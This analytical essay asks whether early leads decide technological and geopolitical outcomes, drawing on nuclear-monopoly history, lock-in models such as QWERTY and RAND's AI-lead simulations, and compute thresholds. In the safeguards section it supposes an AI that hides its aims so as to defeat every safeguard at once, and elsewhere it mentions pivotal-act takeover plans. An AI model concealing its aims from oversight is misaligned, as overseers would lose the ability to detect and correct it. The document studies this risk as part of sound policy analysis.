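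These lists are less reliable than they appear. Ogburn and Thomas took theirs from histories of science, so most entries are discoveries in subjects such as astronomy and mathematics, and they admitted that one person's contribution was sometimes much more complete than another's. They counted Kant in 1755 and Laplace in 1796 as discoverers of the same theory of the solar system's origin, despite the 41-year gap. Lemley names Fust as someone who worked on movable type independently of Gutenberg, but Fust paid for Gutenberg's work.

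IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) contends that none of the examples it examines was nearly simultaneous. Lemley had written that William Sawyer and Albon Man invented the light bulb and that Edison merely found a better filament. The critique notes that the courts ruled for Edison and that Sawyer and Man's lamps burned out within a few hours. A lamp that lasts an evening may use the same idea as one that lasts for weeks, but it can't replace gas lighting. How often people count inventions as simultaneous depends heavily on whether they mean the idea or a version good enough to use.

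A list of coincidences also cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out the inventions that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that start from a whole field instead. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they solve, rival teams independently solved about 3% of the structures. Official disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of American patents.

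Clancy uses such rates to estimate how long the world would wait if a discoverer gave up. If the chance that somebody else makes the discovery in any year is *p*, the chance that nobody has made it after *n* years is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a discovery has a 3% chance of being made each year, there is a 54% chance that it will remain unmade after 20 years. If the annual chance is 10%, that falls to 12%. The annual chance is probably higher for discoveries that people already expect to be important, since these attract more researchers. Clancy concludes that the main body of knowledge would survive the loss of almost any individual, but many smaller discoveries would not.

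The Cold War offers a partial test, because mathematicians on the two sides had limited contact for decades. After the Soviet Union opened up, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on problems like one that had stumped him for 20 years. Whole areas of mathematics had developed on one side and hardly at all on the other. Even so, Clancy notes that it is far from clear that American mathematics improved much once ideas could move freely.

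Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, examined about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. In 105 cases (55%), more than one person had described a workable design or made a serious attempt. In 72 cases (38%), more than one had succeeded or come close. The share was much the same for electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions. Potter started from a list of inventions chosen for their importance, not because several people had invented them, so this is better evidence than Lemley's examples. He still had to make many judgments about whether inventors had copied one another, and he counted a 1926 patent for a transistor that nobody could have built with the materials of the time. Well over half of the inventions had no known second success, though some of those may have had a rival who stopped on hearing that the problem was solved.

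An invention can therefore change history even if no single inventor does. Suppose five teams are trying to make a vaccine, and each independently has a 60% chance of success within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. If any one team dropped out, it would still be 97%, so no single team makes much difference. If all five dropped out, there would be no vaccine.

The owner might still matter, because a rival could have used the same invention differently, but the record is mixed. According to Lemley, the Wright brothers' patent lawsuits delayed better airplanes for more than a decade, until the American government intervened during the First World War. But Watt's patents drove other engineers toward the high-pressure engines that eventually proved more useful. Guglielmo Marconi owned important radio patents but thought of radio mainly as a telegraph for ships and did not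 foresee broadcasting. First owners have often delayed others or made a fortune, but they have seldom foreseen how their invention would be used, which limits how much they could have decided even with complete control.

### Cyrus Field and the Atlantic cable

Cyrus Field, the businessman behind the Atlantic telegraph, may be an exception to the rule that if one person hadn't done something, somebody else soon would have. He contributed persistence rather than the invention of the telegraph, which several people had developed at about the same time. In 1865, as Grace recounts, the crew of the *Great Eastern* had laid more than a thousand miles of cable when it broke and the end sank. In 1866 the ship reached the other side with a working cable, and messages were apparently passing within a day.

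Field seems to have changed when fast communication between North America and Europe began, and perhaps its route, but not whether it came. Western Union had begun building a rival line to Europe through Alaska and Siberia, and gave it up in 1867 because the Atlantic cable worked. The overland line would have taken longer to finish and been harder to maintain, but it would probably have connected the two continents within several years.

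A few years' difference in when an invention arrives can matter in a crisis. When the American navy seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship in 1861, Britain and the United States came close to war, and messages took nearly two weeks to cross the ocean. Some historians think the delay gave both governments time to calm down. If the transatlantic cable of 1858 had lasted, the crisis might have gone differently, for better or worse. Field could not have known which, so even here he could not have chosen the most important result of his influence.

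### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union first tested one at the end of August 1949. For four years, only the United States had a weapon thousands of times as powerful for its weight as any earlier explosive. If being first with a technology ever gives its owner control of the world, it should have done so during those years.

American leaders did not know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. Some of the project's scientific leaders had said three or four. As late as July 1949, American intelligence considered the middle of 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union copied its first bomb from the American design, which spies had supplied, but it still had to find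 uranium and build reactors. The historian David Holloway estimated that the spying had saved it a year or two.

The American lead in usable atomic weapons was much smaller than its lead in knowledge. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. It kept them in pieces, and a trained crew of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. President Truman was shocked when officials told him in April 1947 how few bombs there were. Meanwhile, the American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to 1.5 million, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe.

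In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or its army to stop advancing. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the war against Germany and had kept fighting.

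The monopoly was also hard to use in negotiations. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, more cooperative. Molotov made jokes about it and conceded almost nothing. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its own bombs, but the Soviet Union refused to accept inspections while the Americans still had bombs. The bomb did not prevent a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in 1948 or the communist victory in China the following year.

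The American atomic monopoly may have discouraged open attacks. When the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, though the planes were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Soviet forces did not attack the cargo planes supplying the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade after eleven months. Soviet troops had also withdrawn from northern Iran in 1946 under American pressure. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran, but historians have found no record of one.

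Some Americans wanted to use the country's atomic lead while it lasted. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Yudkowsky later described a similar "pivotal act", carried out with AI instead of bombers. Truman rejected such proposals, and in 1950 he said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

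Historians disagree about what held the United States back and what the bomb achieved. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that American leaders bombed Japan partly to make the Soviet Union easier to manage in Europe. Barton Bernstein and others replied that those leaders wanted to end the war and saw the effect on Moscow as a bonus. Holloway, who used Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concluded that the monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force, because he feared a war, but less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak. That would explain both the failure in London and his restraint over Berlin.

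In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), George Quester asked why the United States had not threatened the Soviet Union with atomic attack to keep it from building a bomb. Nina Tannenwald has emphasized growing moral revulsion against nuclear weapons. Marc Trachtenberg found that more American officials and scientists had supported preventive war than people later remembered, and that the government became bolder after it rearmed in the early 1950s. The shortage of bombs and soldiers is enough to explain why the United States did not dominate the world in 1946 or 1947. It explains 1949 less well, because the arsenal was growing quickly by then. A more ruthless government might have acted before the Soviet Union could catch up. Even that government would have had to occupy an enormous country or keep bombing it, because Soviet engineers would still have known how to build reactors.

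### The monopoly as a precedent for AI

Dumbacher (2025) argues in *The Path of Most Resistance* that comparing AGI with nuclear weapons is a mistake. Governments made the same misleading comparison with earlier information technologies, and Dumbacher sees AGI as another of these. It could have sudden military effects only after armed forces had built it into their weapons and procedures. Rivals could see what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but they might not be able to tell what an AI could do. Dumbacher infers that treaties like those limiting nuclear weapons are unlikely for AGI, because such treaties depend on things that inspectors can count or see.

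*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views about where the danger lies. James Fearon argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of its weapons at once, using a plan it could not have tested. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep its controls off computer networks. Even a country with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. Sam Winter-Levy made a similar objection to Davidson's argument about one country outgrowing the rest.

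Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to make its nuclear weapons useless might attack first. The Soviet Union could not have done that in 1946 because it had no way to strike the United States with comparable force. Today several countries that might fall behind in AI already have nuclear weapons. Sarah Kreps thinks this danger grows the longer governments remain unsure what AI can do, so a fast and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, expects a fast race to make developers careless. Both could be right, because a government could know more about its rival's AI and still have less time to test its own.

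The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s is strong evidence that owning a far better weapon does not automatically give a country control over others. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could also supply the production capacity and manpower the United States lacked. The Americans had to make plutonium slowly, train crews and persuade tired soldiers to stay in uniform. A government with millions of capable AIs and automated factories might find it much easier to produce weapons and run a conquered country. But the leader of an AI race would probably have to consider whether a rival could destroy its capital in reply, which Truman never had to do.

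## How early leads and choices can become permanent

Some technologies become more attractive to the next user with each new one. The economic history article *Path Dependence* explains that a railway benefits more from a track gauge when more of its connecting lines use it. A small lead in such a technology can grow by itself until choosing differently is impractical for almost everyone. Nuclear weapons did not work this way. The growing American stockpile made it no harder for the Soviet Union to build its own bomb and end the American monopoly.

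Economists call an outcome path dependent if, in the long run, it depends on early events that looked minor at the time. Lock-in means that an established outcome has become very difficult or impossible to leave. Neither requires a sudden jump, so if AI works this way, its progress could be perfectly smooth and still include leverage points.

### An urn with two balls

The Pólya urn is a simple model of how an early lead can become permanent. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. The balls might stand for the users of two products, with each new user copying a randomly chosen earlier one. The urn gains exactly one ball per step, so its growth has no jumps. Mathematicians have studied such urns for more than a century, according to Mailler's *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's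 Urn* (2023).

The expected final share of red balls always equals the current share. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the expected final share of red is two-thirds. If the first ball is blue, it is one-third. The first draw therefore makes a difference of one-third to the expected final share. When the urn holds 100 balls, the next draw makes a difference of only 1/101, or about one percentage point.

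Deliberately changing the outcome also takes more effort as time goes on. At the start, adding one red ball raises red's expected share from a half to two-thirds. With 50 balls of each color in the urn, the same change takes 50 red balls, and with 500 of each, it takes 500. Once the urn holds 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, red's final share has about a 95% chance of being between 50% and 70%.

Both colors survive in this urn, however, and at the start every final share is equally likely. For one color to take over, a lead has to give a larger advantage. Suppose the chance of drawing a color is proportional to the square of its number of balls. After the first draw, the chance that the second ball matches it is 4/5. If it does, the chance for the third is 9/10, then 16/17, and so on. The first draw adds no more balls than any other, but there is a 54% chance that every later draw matches it,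 which shuts out the other color for good.

*History Matters* warns that the urn is only a simplified model of competition between standards, because it leaves out strategies real competitors would use to change the odds, such as cutting prices to gain customers.

### Arthur's competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur's 1983 paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* models a market with two new technologies and two equally common kinds of buyer, each with a natural preference for a different technology. The buyers arrive in random order, and each technology improves as more people adopt it.

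Suppose that, if technologies A and B had the same number of users, half the buyers would get $95 more value from A and the other half would get $95 more from B. Each existing user makes a technology worth $10 more to the next buyer. At first, buyers follow their own tastes, and the lead moves back and forth at random. But once A is ten users ahead, its extra users add $100 of value, more than the $95 advantage B has for the buyers who prefer it. Those buyers now choose A too, so its lead keeps growing.

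In this example, it takes 100 purchases on average before one technology locks in. Until then, every purchase raises or lowers A's chance of winning by five percentage points, no matter how many came before it. After lock-in, no ordinary purchase makes any difference. In the urn, by contrast, the influence of each draw declines from the start. Someone who knew the number of users but not the buyers' tastes could not tell how close lock-in was.

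After lock-in, a subsidy can still undo the result, but the amount needed rises quickly as the leader gets further ahead. When technology A is ten users ahead, a subsidy of just over $5 is enough to win back B's natural customers, but when A is 100 users ahead, it takes more than $905. Arthur concluded that small subsidies fail once a technology has locked in, while a large one may drive out the other technology instead.

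The lock-in result depends on technologies improving with use. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. When all the competing technologies behave like that, the leader becomes less attractive as it spreads, so they share the market and early accidents average out. Arthur adds that even technologies that improve with use can share a market if the improvements eventually run out. His basic model also leaves out owners who set prices and buyers who look ahead. Looking ahead may not prevent lock-in, though, since Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, finds that expectations about what others will choose can make it worse.

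His introductory example is an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once nearly everyone drives on the left, a modest payment won't persuade any one driver to switch. A government can still move everyone at once, as Sweden did when it changed sides overnight in September 1967. So a late act can work, but it has to be much larger than the early accident it reverses and requires someone with authority over all the drivers.

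### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that struck the paper jammed if a typist hit their keys in quick succession. The paper was out of sight, so the typist might not notice a jam until the machine had printed a string of identical letters. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacturing, and its mechanics made the last changes. The top row then contained every letter in "TYPE WRITER", so a salesman could impress customers by typing the name quickly.

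In the early 1880s, Americans probably owned no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Competitors were already selling machines without the jamming problem, some with a keyboard whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. In the late 1880s, people learned to type without looking at the keys, using a method designed for Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had, and offices wanted the one that most typists knew. Since manufacturers could change their keys cheaply and typists could not easily change their habits, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too between 1895 and 1905. The economic historian Paul David concluded that competition had led the industry to settle too early on "the wrong system".

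Paul David's evidence that QWERTY was the wrong standard came mainly from a keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey designed in the 1930s. An Apple advertisement claimed that people could type 20% to 40% faster on it. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, the extra speed paid for retraining typists within ten days of their return to full-time work. However, Liebowitz and Margolis's *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. Three ergonomic studies it cites found advantages of 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% for Dvorak's keyboard. In a 1956 test for the American government, typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard did no better than typists who got extra practice on QWERTY.

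If retraining on a faster keyboard layout takes 20 working days, a typist who becomes 30% faster makes up the lost time in 67 days, but one who becomes 5% faster needs 400. Even the smaller gain would be worthwhile over a career, but, as David points out, an employer has little reason to pay for a skill that the typist can take to another firm. QWERTY may therefore be locked in and worse than the alternative, with a difference so small that few people have a reason to care.

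Part of the dispute is about definitions. An article on FindLaw counts an outcome as lock-in only if a better alternative exists, people know about it and switching would not cost much. QWERTY has not clearly passed that test. But a choice can be permanent without being inefficient. As Arthur notes, some early clocks ran counterclockwise, and clockmakers abandoned that convention after about 1550, though neither direction is better. In a contest for power, the loser would care about losing even if the winner were equally capable.

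The rebuttal by Liebowitz and Margolis is a strong argument against the claim that the market chose badly, but a weaker one against the claim that a small early lead settled the choice. Still, if QWERTY was as good as its rivals, it may have won partly on merit, and nobody can repeat the competition of the 1890s to check.

### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is an example with much more money at stake. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water to carry away heat and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Others use gas and graphite, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

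Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, writes that the light-water design, which engineers considered inferior, prevailed over other reactor designs largely because it was adopted early and developed heavily. The American navy chose light water because it wanted reactors compact enough for submarines. When electric utilities became interested, American manufacturers already had years of experience with the design. They learned more from each plant they built, and each one made the next order look less risky.

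Nobody can be sure that the other designs would have been better, because they were never funded or used as much. In Arthur's model this problem is unavoidable, since a technology's quality depends partly on how many people have used it. The lock-in was also incomplete, as Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors for decades and Canada still relies on heavy-water reactors.

Reactors are stronger evidence than keyboards that early decisions can have lasting effects, because an industry that has trained its engineers and built its factories around one design cannot switch as easily as a typist can. But the early decision was a deliberate one by a government that spent heavily on it, not a small accident. The navy had the most influence over the way much of the world would generate nuclear power, but its goal was to power submarines.

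### When the lead belongs to a country

When a design locks in, its first owner does not necessarily stay ahead. Remington's competitors could adopt QWERTY and keep selling their own typewriters. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, modeled the case where the lead itself becomes hard to undo. The study, published in February 2026, defines a decisive economic advantage as a state in which a country's early lead keeps widening by itself until its rival has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter.

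Davidson's simplest model of one country outgrowing the others had a single feedback, from the size of an economy to its growth. RAND's has several. It follows a leader and a follower, either of which may be one country or a group of allies, and tracks three main gaps between them:

- **Technology:** how good each side's AI is.
- **Deployment:** how much of the economy's work the AI does.
- **Hardware:** how much computing capacity each side has to run it.

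A fourth gap, in other kinds of capital, matters when investment is slow to respond. Together, these gaps determine the gap in income. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two sides are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

If there is plenty of hardware and the leader's initial head start has ended, the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z* change each year as follows:

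change in *x* = *βz* − *ax*

change in *z* = *ρx* − *bz*

Here *β* is how strongly deployment improves the technology, for example by providing data and experience, and *ρ* is how strongly better technology increases deployment. The decay rates, *a* and *b*, are how quickly each gap would close by itself as the follower copies the leader.

AI that improves itself would make *a* negative, because a lead in technology would then widen by itself. But even if *a* and *b* are both positive, the lead grows when

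*β* × *ρ* > *a* × *b*

A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of *ρ*/*b*, which can sustain a technology gap of *βρ*/(*ab*). If *βρ*/(*ab*) is above 1, the leader gets further ahead with each cycle. As with Yudkowsky's uranium piles, a small difference near the threshold decides whether the process grows or dies out, though here it may take years for anyone to notice.

In the scenario RAND calls the development flywheel, the feedbacks *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9 and both decay rates are 0.2. The lead grows because the product of the feedbacks, 0.81, is larger than the product of the decay rates, 0.04. If the leader begins 10% ahead in both technology and deployment, each ratio roughly squares every year, rising from 1.1 to 21 after five years. In the "scaling wall" scenario, *β* is 0.05, *ρ* is 0.1 and both decay rates are 0.25. The product of the feedbacks is then 0.005, smaller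 than the decay rates' product of 0.0625, so the lead shrinks and eventually halves about every four years.

### What scarce hardware changes

No country could square its lead every year for long, because it would run out of chips and electricity. The model then limits deployment to what the hardware can support, and the lead has to grow in another way. The leader earns more, spends some of the extra income on hardware, deploys more AI and learns from using it. If *μ* is how strongly extra income widens the hardware gap and *c* is how quickly that gap closes by itself, then a lead grows, when other investment responds quickly, if

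*β* × *μ* > *a* × (*c* − *μ*)

The values that RAND chose for three of its scenarios give these results:

| Scenario | With ample hardware | With scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: shrinks | 0.0005 against 0.06: shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: grows | 0.01 against 0.015: shrinks |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: grows | 0.09 against 0.02: grows |

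In the "stable gap" scenario, only a shortage of hardware keeps the lead from growing. But the lead eventually shrinks so slowly that it takes about 30 years to halve, so a lead can last for a generation without meeting the condition for growth. In the flywheel scenario, scarce hardware slows the lead's growth but does not stop it, and the ratio takes about four and a half years to square instead of one.

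Hardware also complicates the argument that copying will keep countries close together. DeepSeek narrowed the gap in technology in January 2025, when it appeared to match the best American models. But RAND points out in its summary of the study that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's do not necessarily narrow the gap in deployment, and do not narrow the gap in infrastructure at all. A follower could have models as good as the leader's and still fall behind because it could not run as many copies.

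### What the 4,000 simulations show

Nobody knows how strong these feedbacks are, so RAND ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a temporary head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. RAND paid special attention to runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which would require the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

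| Length of head start | Lead shrinks (fast investment) | Lead shrinks (slow investment) | Hundredfold lead (fast investment) | Hundredfold lead (slow investment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold. On average, the leader in those runs was only about 30% richer after 20 years.

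In RAND's model, a longer head start made a hundredfold lead more likely but hardly changed how often the lead shrank. This is because, in the model's equations, whether a lead grows depends on the strengths of the feedbacks, and the head start affects how large the lead is when those feedbacks begin to dominate. In Arthur's model, by contrast, a lead has to reach a certain size before it locks in. If RAND's model is right about how AI works, even a tiny lead could become permanent under some conditions, and a very large one would fade under others.

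Of the 2,024 hundredfold leads, 1,942 (about 96%) came from runs in which AI improved itself. In 80 of the other 82, the leader pulled ahead mainly by reinvesting its income in hardware. The remaining two depended on the flywheel alone.

The condition for the flywheel is easy to meet within the study's ranges. If both decay rates are 0.2, about five out of six random pairs of *β* and *ρ* meet it. But deployment usually grows until hardware runs short, and then the harder condition applies. The limited supply of computing power is therefore much of the reason leads stay small, and anything that made hardware cheap and plentiful would make the flywheel more dangerous.

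These shares depend on the ranges RAND chose for its inputs, so they are not probabilities that one country will dominate. RAND chose wide ranges because there was little or no evidence to narrow them. The most important range, from −0.30 to 0.50, is for the rate at which the technology gap changes by itself. In the model, AI improves itself whenever this rate is above zero. RAND treated every value as equally likely, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed self-improving AI from the start. The upper end of the range comes from multiplying several rough assumptions, including that the leader would keep a quarter of its extra speed in software despite copying by the follower.

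The results depend heavily on how many runs included self-improving AI. By a rough calculation, about 2,500 runs did, and 78% of those produced a hundredfold lead, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. If just a tenth of the runs had included self-improving AI, and those two proportions had stayed the same, about 13% of all runs would have ended in a hundredfold lead instead of half. Nearly two-fifths of those leads would have arisen without self-improving AI, instead of 4%. We can't infer much about the world from either headline figure without better evidence on how likely AI is to improve itself.

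The model also assumes that AI can do all human work and stays under its owners' control. It leaves out third countries, alliances and war, and it keeps the strengths of the feedbacks constant. RAND notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, a runaway lead would level off at some very large size. The simulations still show that a lead can reinforce itself even when rivals copy the technology and AI does not improve itself. Within these ranges, however, the lead seldom becomes enormous that way.

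### Acting early and acting late

RAND also tested what a follower could do to stop a runaway lead. It restarted each simulation that had ended in a hundredfold lead from the point where the leader became five times as rich as the follower, and let the follower act from then on. One policy, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and makes its hardware harder to expand. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits how widely the leader can sell and deploy its AI, for example through technical standards and restrictions on what governments buy. The strong version of each policy changes the simulation's parameters three times as much as the weak version.

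| Policy at a fivefold lead | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, without self-improving AI | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, without self-improving AI | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Denial, with self-improving AI | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Containment, with self-improving AI | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Each percentage is the share of hundredfold leads that the follower averted by year 20. Denial works better because it acts against several feedbacks at once. Where AI improves itself, even strong denial usually fails, and when it fails, it delays the hundredfold lead by an average of only 1.3 years.

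Acting early can delay a growing lead without stopping it, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's grows at a continuous rate of 0.30 a year, and the follower can cut that rate to 0.26. If the follower acts when the leader is five times as rich, the leader becomes a hundred times as rich after 4.0 years instead of 3.5. If it acts when the leader is only twice as rich, reaching that hundredfold lead takes 7.3 years instead of 6.3. Acting earlier doubles the delay from half a year to a year, but the lead still grows without limit. If the original rate had been 0.03, the same cut of 0.04 would have made the lead shrink.

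The results without self-improving AI look far more hopeful, but they come from only about 80 runs. Some of the successes may also have only postponed a hundredfold lead. Leads typically take about 14.5 years to grow that large in these runs, compared with about ten when AI improves itself, so a six-year delay pushes many of them past the end of the simulation. Postponement can't be the whole explanation, though, since under strong denial the final lead was below fiftyfold in 86% of cases.

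In its summary, RAND says that weak early action works better than strong late action. The detailed results support this more strongly in some cases than in others. With self-improving AI, strong denial averts about a quarter of the hundredfold leads if it begins early, but that share falls quickly as the follower waits. Without self-improving AI, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points, and only the weaker versions lose much from a delay. At a fivefold lead, the strong version also averts three times as many hundredfold leads as the weak one. A follower that can act forcefully may therefore be able to wait for some time if AI is not improving itself.

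The follower also has to know whether the lead will fade or keep growing. In RAND's four illustrative scenarios, the gaps follow the same path while the leader's head start lasts and diverge only afterward, so the follower cannot tell from the size of the gap alone during that time. RAND therefore recommends measuring the feedbacks themselves, such as how fast each side is deploying AI, how much it spends on hardware and how much its models improve through use. Companies and governments hold much of that information, and the side that is ahead has little reason to share it.

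## Whether a gradual transition removes the case for one decisive intervention

People who expect AI to advance through many small steps often see little point in looking for one decisive thing to do about it. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The transition to powerful AI will be gradual.
2. When change is gradual, no single moment, actor or tool fixes the outcome.
3. The search for one decisive intervention is therefore misguided, and people should support many modest ones instead.

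The evidence for gradual progress is fairly good. METR's measurements show AI improving faster than it used to, but the clearest jumps so far equal months of earlier progress, not decades. AI succeeded more suddenly in mathematics, so particular abilities may still appear suddenly.

The claim that gradual change has no decisive moment is much weaker. In a Pólya urn, each draw adds one ball of the color drawn, yet the first draw affects the final mix far more than the hundredth. Small improvements can also add up to a new capability, as when airplanes got a little better each year until one could cross the Atlantic.

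The conclusion also does not follow from the premises alone. No single Swedish driver could have changed which side of the road everyone used, but in 1967 the government did it overnight. Someone with enough authority may be able to change the course of a process deliberately, even if no single act would have decided it otherwise. And if no intervention is enough by itself, one may still do far more good than the others, which would be a reason to look for it.

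### What gradual progress weakens

Gradual progress counts most against plans that depend on surprise. If weaker AI systems come first and people can buy them, governments and competitors will know roughly what to expect. A company that hoped to win outright, or to carry out a pivotal act before anyone could object, would have to hide its intentions for years from rivals with systems nearly as good as its own.

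Plans built around a single machine also look worse in a gradual transition. Suppose AI passes through ten dangerous generations, each with an independent 95% chance of being safe. The chance that all ten are safe is 60%. Making one generation perfectly safe raises that only to 63%, but a method that makes every generation 99% safe raises it to 90%. So no single machine matters as much as a training method, law or inspection system that carries over from each generation to the next.

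Even in a gradual transition, one intervention could be decisive for other reasons. An AI that can run nearly all of a research program may be worth little until it can run the whole program, even if it improves slowly. Advanced chips depend on one company, ASML, whether AI improves smoothly or in jumps. And where a lead reinforces itself, as in RAND's simulations, acting early can achieve more than acting late.

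### Five safeguards

Whether to concentrate effort depends on how the safeguards work together. Suppose there are five independent safeguards, each with a 90% chance of holding.

| Safeguards | Chance of success if all five must hold | Chance of success if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| All at 90% | 59% | 99.999% |
| One perfect, the others at 90% | 66% | 100% |
| All at 92% | 66% | 99.9997% |

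If all five safeguards must hold, perfecting one helps about as much as raising each by two percentage points. The last few points are usually the hardest to gain, so spreading the effort would probably be easier. If any one safeguard is enough, perfecting one prevents failure entirely, although five good ones would already fail together only once in 100,000 times.

Real safeguards are seldom equally good. If four of them hold 99% of the time and the fifth only 50%, the chance that all five hold is 48%. Perfecting the weak one doubles that chance to 96%, while perfecting any one of the others raises it by less than a percentage point. So even when many safeguards are necessary, one of them can deserve most of the money.

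Safeguards are also seldom independent. Suppose there are five, any one of which is enough to prevent failure, and the chance of all five failing would be 1 in 100,000 if they were independent. If there is a 5% chance that an AI has learned to hide its aims in a way that defeats all five, the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 20, and a sixth safeguard with the same weakness would not help. Someone who found and fixed the shared weakness would achieve more than someone who kept adding safeguards.

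### Limits on computing power

Computing power is the most obvious chokepoint. Chips are expensive physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and AI developers need enormous numbers of them. Some regulations therefore single out AI models whose training took more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, it called a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations a starting point.

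That threshold now misses many capable models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic says most Claude models this year used under 10²⁶ FLOPs in training") quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. McCandlish still considers computing power an important basis for AI research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

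A lower threshold means watching many more places. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second at 40% of its top speed, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 30,000 of them 100 days. That is only 0.15% of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. A project of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need about 3,000 chips for the same period, and the world has enough for more than 6,000 clusters of that size.

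The leading developers also do not own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably account for less than half. A rule that covered only these five would therefore probably not apply to most of the world's AI chips.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the LessWrong forum, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another reader inferred that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

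Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, and that its strongest ones might be the exceptions. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the new methods of 2026 are three times as efficient (both figures are guesses), a developer would still need 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match it.

The way algorithms improve may also help inspectors. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations but four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. A small secret project would then gain less from published research than a large open one, and control over large clusters would remain valuable.

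### Limits on models and on research

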